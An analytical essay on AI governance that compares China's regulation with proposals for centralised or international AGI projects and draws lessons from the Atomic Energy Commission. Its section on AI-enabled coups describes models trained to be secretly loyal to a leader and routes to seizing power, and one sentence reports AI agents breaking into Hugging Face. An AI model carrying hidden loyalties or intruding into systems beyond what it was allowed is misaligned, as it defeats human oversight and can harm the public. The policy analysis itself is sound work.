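### The case for the Chinese approach

China has had binding rules on algorithms since 2022, years before any American state regulated frontier models. Officials publish many of their drafts, listen to experts and change provisions that would not work. They can also test an idea as a voluntary standard and make it compulsory later, which suits a technology that changes every few months. No company can finance a campaign against a legislator who proposes stricter rules. If China's leaders became convinced that a model was dangerous, they could stop it without the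 60 votes that most bills need in the US Senate.

Some signs suggest they might. Ding Xuexiang warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of AI in biology. Asia Society expects warnings from the CAC to reach China's top leaders quickly, because Cai Qi is above the agency and close to Xi.

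The Chinese government certainly has power over companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Since September 2026 the commerce ministry and other agencies have been able to restrict the travel of Chinese citizens who break technology-export rules in ways that may endanger national security (CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*). They could perhaps stop an engineer who published a restricted model without permission from leaving the country.

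But the same power makes policy unstable. In *High Wire* (2024), Zhang argues that Chinese regulators tend to do too little until the leaders signal concern and then do too much, because no court or rival agency dares to slow them. The campaign that began with Ant frightened investors, and by 2023 the leaders were courting private companies again. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that officials can force a laboratory to cooperate but not to stay at the frontier, because its best researchers may leave or lose the freedom to experiment. It predicts that the government will keep steering private laboratories rather than seize them.

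### Who can check the state

Chinese courts and journalists restrain companies. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on 7 September 2026 on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false statements by AI. In 2020 a law professor, Guo Bing, won a case against a Hangzhou wildlife park that had required visitors to use facial recognition. The same year, a magazine investigation showed how delivery apps' algorithms pushed drivers to ride dangerously, and the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for these workers.

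The police face much less scrutiny. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and found that it directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. These people could not appeal to an independent court, Chinese newspapers could not campaign for them, and no opposition party could promise to shut the system down.

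A Chinese developer could not keep its models out of mass surveillance. Anthropic at least tried to, and an American judge ruled that the government had punished it illegally. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese policy on military AI does not allow a private laboratory to refuse on moral grounds. Such a refusal would be impractical for open models anyway, because the police or the army can download one and use it without asking the company that made it.

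## Proposals for a government-run AI project

The governments described so far test, restrict or steer models that companies build. Bostrom noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that no national government was running its own frontier AI project, at least publicly. The argument about a centralised project therefore rests on proposals and on what happened when the United States gave its government a monopoly over an earlier dangerous technology.

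Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at essentially all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. Many come from people who take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly build much more capable successors.

### Aschenbrenner's national project

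In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He imagined a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies, which would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He did not expect the army to employ the researchers.

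Aschenbrenner's main argument is that no private company could stop China's intelligence service from stealing its model weights without the government's help, if the service made that its first priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. But the government could protect several private laboratories, as it protects several arms manufacturers, so the danger of theft is a better argument for government security than for merging them.

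Aschenbrenner also argues that one merged project would have time to be careful. It could delay a training run by three months to investigate a warning sign, while competing companies would need an agreement to do the same. Some people inside the companies also worry about speed. In September 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A law that slowed every developer would also address this concern. Aschenbrenner doubts that legislation could keep up with an intelligence explosion, in which officials might have to make life-or-death decisions every week. He is also not confident that a government project would handle those decisions competently.

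His forecast has partly come true. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to alarm Washington around this time. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in 2026, but the president responded with a voluntary accord and a task force rather than a merger.

### Control without ownership

Some analysts expect the government to take control of the laboratories without owning them, an approach they call soft nationalisation. Officials could station representatives in the laboratories, appoint directors, approve large training runs in advance or ration computing power. Full nationalisation would be much harder, because several of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars and have built the rest of their business around AI.

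Soft nationalisation would roughly resemble the existing American defence industry. Bostrom points out that the industry's large contractors are private companies, but the government is their main customer, places its own staff in their factories, controls who may see their secrets and can put its orders ahead of others. Soft nationalisation of AI has arguably begun, since the Pentagon has threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and the Commerce Department has forced two of the company's models offline. As these episodes illustrate, its main weakness is that each agency uses whatever powers it has and nobody designs the overall system.

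Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government might be able to use existing law to in effect stop frontier training everywhere else, without buying any laboratories. It would use the Defense Production Act to claim the necessary chips for itself. Whether it could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

### Sharing a project with allies

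Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips. Starting with a pilot is an advantage over Aschenbrenner's sudden merger, because governments could discover that they were bad at running the project before they had closed off the alternatives.

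Belfield's case depends on AI training becoming too expensive for almost any company. If trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did and as much electricity as a city of a million people. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better methods made huge data centres unnecessary.

The research organisation Forethought has published the most detailed international design, including a draft treaty. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models the project on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. Nine founding countries would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban large training runs that the project had not approved. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip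 supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could make routine decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes. If all the non-founding shareholders opposed a major decision, the United States would need the support of almost all of the other eight founders, whose combined 15 per cent would bring the total to 67. Each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

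The author doubts that the United States would accept those switches and has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. Ratification would be another obstacle, because a treaty needs two thirds of the US Senate and AI bills already struggle to get 60 votes.

### Bostrom's widely held companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI, with people and governments worldwide able to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous model, but would promise not to nationalise them. Foreign governments with a stake would have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it. To make the promise harder to break, a company might put some data centres abroad, or give several countries cryptographic keys so that the centres could run only while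 enough of them agreed.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American monopoly. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so even if they all shared control of a national project equally, 95.8 per cent of humanity would have none. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, for perfect equality, to 1, when one person has everything. Such a project would score 0.96, while he estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92.

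The gap is small, and the comparison equates owning shares with having influence. Wide ownership would spread profits more reliably than control. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but its seven co-founders kept just over half of the votes on most matters. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry a thousand times as many votes as others, and founders are among the possible holders of the high-vote shares.

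### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if a single project did all Western AGI work, leaving aside who owns the laboratories.

A single project would have no Western competitors, so its managers would have less reason to skimp on safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect only a modest gain from this. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and a government could regulate several projects instead of merging them. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible.

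A merged project's effect on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. A country can stop for six months at a dangerous moment if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only three months ahead. Pooling the West's chips would probably lengthen the lead. But China's leaders might respond by merging their own laboratories, or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic. And if Congress had paid for it in order to beat China, the project's leaders might find it politically impossible to pause, however far ahead they were. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merged project could make racing with China better or worse.

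Hadshar and Davidson are similarly unsure whether centralising would make theft more likely. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target. If spies had an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each of three projects, they would have a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Merging the projects would cut this to 10 per cent if the spies tried no harder, but would make theft more likely if the larger prize drew enough extra effort to raise their chance above 27 per cent. China could increase its efforts more than a criminal gang could, so Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would do more to protect models from minor thieves than from China.

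They are much more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the rival companies whose engineers are best able to recognise and expose wrongdoing. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also become closely entangled with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Rules could offset some of this, for example by making the project share its models with companies that compete to sell them. But the project's leaders could repeal those rules, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive.

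They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress that they could easily be wrong, and that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

The case for a merger depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Suppose, hypothetically, that a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a lasting dictatorship. If both outcomes are equally bad, someone who puts the initial risk of losing control at 10 per cent should oppose the merger, since it would lower that risk by only 2 points, while someone who puts it at 40 per cent should support the merger, since it would lower the risk by 8.

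Events since 2024 have affected both sides of their argument. They thought it fairly feasible to regulate racing between Western companies, but two years later Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. But a federal judge has also found that the government illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. Under a single national project, the same government would have controlled the country's only frontier developer.

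### A project that becomes a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines what would follow if the first AGI project set off a very large intelligence explosion. The project might soon be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other armies and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then govern the world in practice, whether or not its founders had intended this.

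If that happened, a company would be a poor ruler. Its constitution exists to protect shareholders, and its AI would probably obey the chief executive or the board. A democratic government has at least some experience of limiting political power. Several democracies together would be safer than one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Forethought therefore favours a government-led coalition under an explicitly temporary agreement, which its members would renegotiate once they had AGI to advise them. The agreement would fix each country's voting weight in advance, so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

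A person can accept this and still agree with Hadshar and Davidson, who compare one project with several across all possible futures. *AGI and World Government* considers one of those futures and states that it is not making an all-things-considered case for government leadership.

The two conclusions can also differ because, according to the note, a private company would be the least likely candidate to become a world government, since its own government could watch it and seize it in time. If a company had a 5 per cent chance of ending up in charge of the world, and would rule badly in 80 per cent of those cases, the chance of a bad world government would be 4 per cent. If a national project had a 20 per cent chance of ending up in charge, but would rule badly in only 40 per cent of those cases, the chance would be 8 per cent, so having the government build the AI would be more dangerous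 even though the government would be more likely to rule well.

### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, develops the concern about power by explaining how AI could make it easier to seize illegally. Anyone who does so has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse or raise the alarm. If AI could do their jobs, a leader could manage without most of them.

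A plot is more likely to be exposed if it needs more people. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does so is about 5 per cent when the plot needs five people and 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100) when it needs 100.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could openly deploy AI that obeys him rather than the law. Someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and this might go unnoticed while the army and civil service came to depend on the model. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else could.

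Heads of government are well placed to use AI to seize power, because they already command the army and the police and only need AI to replace the people who might disobey. The same AI would help them stay in power by watching the whole population without a large force of informers who might change sides. A centralised project would also give them exclusive access to the best models, and secrecy laws would make it harder for employees to warn anyone.

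A company's chief executive who tried to seize power would have no army and would be breaking the law from the start, while being watched by a government that could arrest him. A more plausible route is for him to make his models secretly loyal to him, especially if the armed forces buy them. Aschenbrenner thinks it is quite plausible that chief executives with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and notes that AI would by then have replaced most of the employees who might have objected.

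That observation also undermines his proposal. He trusts the state with superintelligence because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. Those checks depend on people whose cooperation the leader needs. If AI can replace the engineers who would have stopped a chief executive, a president could use it to replace resisting officers too.

One advantage of private companies working under public rules is that the company and the government would both have significant power, which Bostrom describes as a kind of dual veto. A president who wanted a model with hidden loyalties would need the company's help, and a chief executive who wanted one would have to get it past government inspectors. The protection disappears if the two conspire, which is easier when a few people control the company's votes. It would be stronger if the models refused to help anyone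 seize power and if outside auditors could search them for hidden loyalties.

### The case against secret development

A national project would probably be secret. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues that secrecy makes people more likely to lose control of AI and concentrates power. If only a small group knows what the newest system can do, few alignment researchers can look for faults in it, and the few leaders in that group decide which warnings to take seriously. These objections apply equally to a company that keeps its best model for internal use.

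Some secrets are worth keeping because publishing a training method helps China as well as independent researchers. But a project can keep its methods secret and still disclose what its models can do, what rules they follow and what went wrong in tests. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* separates decisions about access to algorithms, real-time access to data centres, knowledge of current training runs and how long outsiders should have to wait. The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China in which each side would see enough of the other's work to detect cheating without relying on trust.

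The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a discouraging precedent. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman learned about it only after President Roosevelt's death made him president. Soviet spies inside the project kept Moscow well informed. Aschenbrenner agrees that an AI project should not be hidden from Congress as the Manhattan Project was, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

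### Making a centralised project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. The report describes them as "informed by semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance", meaning interviews in which the researcher prepares the main questions but can follow up on the answers. It does not state how many experts took part, how the author chose them or how many supported each feature. Support for the recommendations therefore comes from their reasoning and precedents rather than from measured agreement among experts.

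| Feature | What it involves | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating information | Urgent alerts, a channel for dissent, whistleblower protection | The National Security Agency to carry alerts; Congress to change the law |
| Emergency pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run for a short time | Project managers; the president, who could also order a halt |
| A board with binding powers | Technical experts approve each major step | Congress to create it; on the models cited, the president to nominate members and the Senate to confirm them |
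| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, another estimates the danger | Probably a special inspector general |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Tracking foreign progress, preparing for threats of war or stolen weights | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
| Verification research | Ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | An Energy Department laboratory, Nvidia, possibly foreign governments |
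| A plan for automated research | Limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own work | Mostly the project's own board and safety teams |

The alerts would follow the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to warn the president of urgent threats. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. The short pauses resemble Toyota's practice of letting any factory worker stop the production line by pulling a cord.

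Letting everyone stop the work makes false alarms more likely, just as giving many people a veto makes a group reject too many good ideas. If each of 300 researchers had a 0.1 per cent chance of halting a run by mistake in a given month, the chance of at least one mistaken halt that month would be about 26 per cent. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the delay by requiring more senior approval the longer a pause lasts, and an hour lost to a false alarm does much less harm than the accident a pause might prevent.

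The board would have the most power. Before each major step, such as starting a large training run or using a new model internally, the technical teams would have to show the board evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. The board is partly modeled on the one that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons plants, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. If an AI board followed the same rules and required a two-thirds vote, a full board would need four votes to approve a step, so one party's members could not approve it alone.

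Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so a project that obeyed these rules would probably have to pause. Politicians who had funded it to win a race would find that hard to accept. To keep them from being frightened into continuing, the study proposes separating the people who estimate China's progress from the people who build AGI, who would gain from exaggerating it. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken estimates of German progress had made their own work less cautious.

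Most of the seven features depend on other agencies or a new statute, and events in 2026 suggest that both would be hard to secure. Officials spent months fighting over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should test models that private companies had already built. A president could use executive powers to create a national project quickly, without waiting for Congress to authorize its binding board. The project could adopt some features alone, such as short pauses and limits on automated research, but these are also the easiest for its leaders to cancel.

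### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has tried a state monopoly on a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's work to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members. The commission built the bombs, ran the laboratories, and owned the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Information about nuclear weapons was secret by default, even if a private scientist produced it. A special committee of Congress oversaw the commission.

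The arrangement achieved some of its aims, since civilians took formal control of the technology from the army and no private company acquired a bomb. But the monopoly did not prevent a race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and American officials then argued over whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme, and a majority of the commissioners agreed with them. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Four years later the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. If the board of an AI project could only advise, the government could overrule its experts in much the same way.

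In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting duties of promoting the industry and regulating its safety. In the mid-1960s an updated study for the commission found that a severe reactor accident could do much more harm than previously estimated, and the commission kept the results from the public until 1973. At hearings in the early 1970s, some of the commission's own researchers revealed doubts about the emergency cooling systems it had been defending.

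The commission used secrecy to protect its reputation as well as the country. In 1947 one of its officials instructed staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if publication might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Outsiders could not easily challenge such decisions because they did not know the documents existed.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, 28 years after creating it. The act separated safety from promotion for civilian reactors by giving their licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research, promotion and weapons work went to another agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department, so the weapons plants still had no independent safety regulator. In 1988, 42 years after creating the original commission, Congress set up an independent advisory board on safety at the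 weapons plants. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the department has to respond to the board's recommendations but does not have to accept them.

A centralised AI project would make the same officials responsible for advancing AI and judging its safety, unless its founders separated those duties from the start. Officials who had promised Congress an American lead would also decide whether the newest model was too dangerous to use, and they could classify the evidence.

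The comparison with the nuclear industry is flawed, however. The government created that industry and could control it from the beginning, whereas it would have to take AI from companies that already have investors, foreign customers and most of the experts. Nuclear material is also easier to guard and detect. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but no physical trace shows whether a data centre has been training a forbidden model, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything. Chips are easier to control than models. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

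The difference between atomic bombs and AI that matters most for the concentration of power is what each can do for a ruler. A president with a monopoly on atomic bombs still needed crews to drop them, and could not use them to run a ministry or watch his opponents. AI may eventually do all of that work, so a state monopoly on it would need stronger outside checks than the Atomic Energy Commission had.
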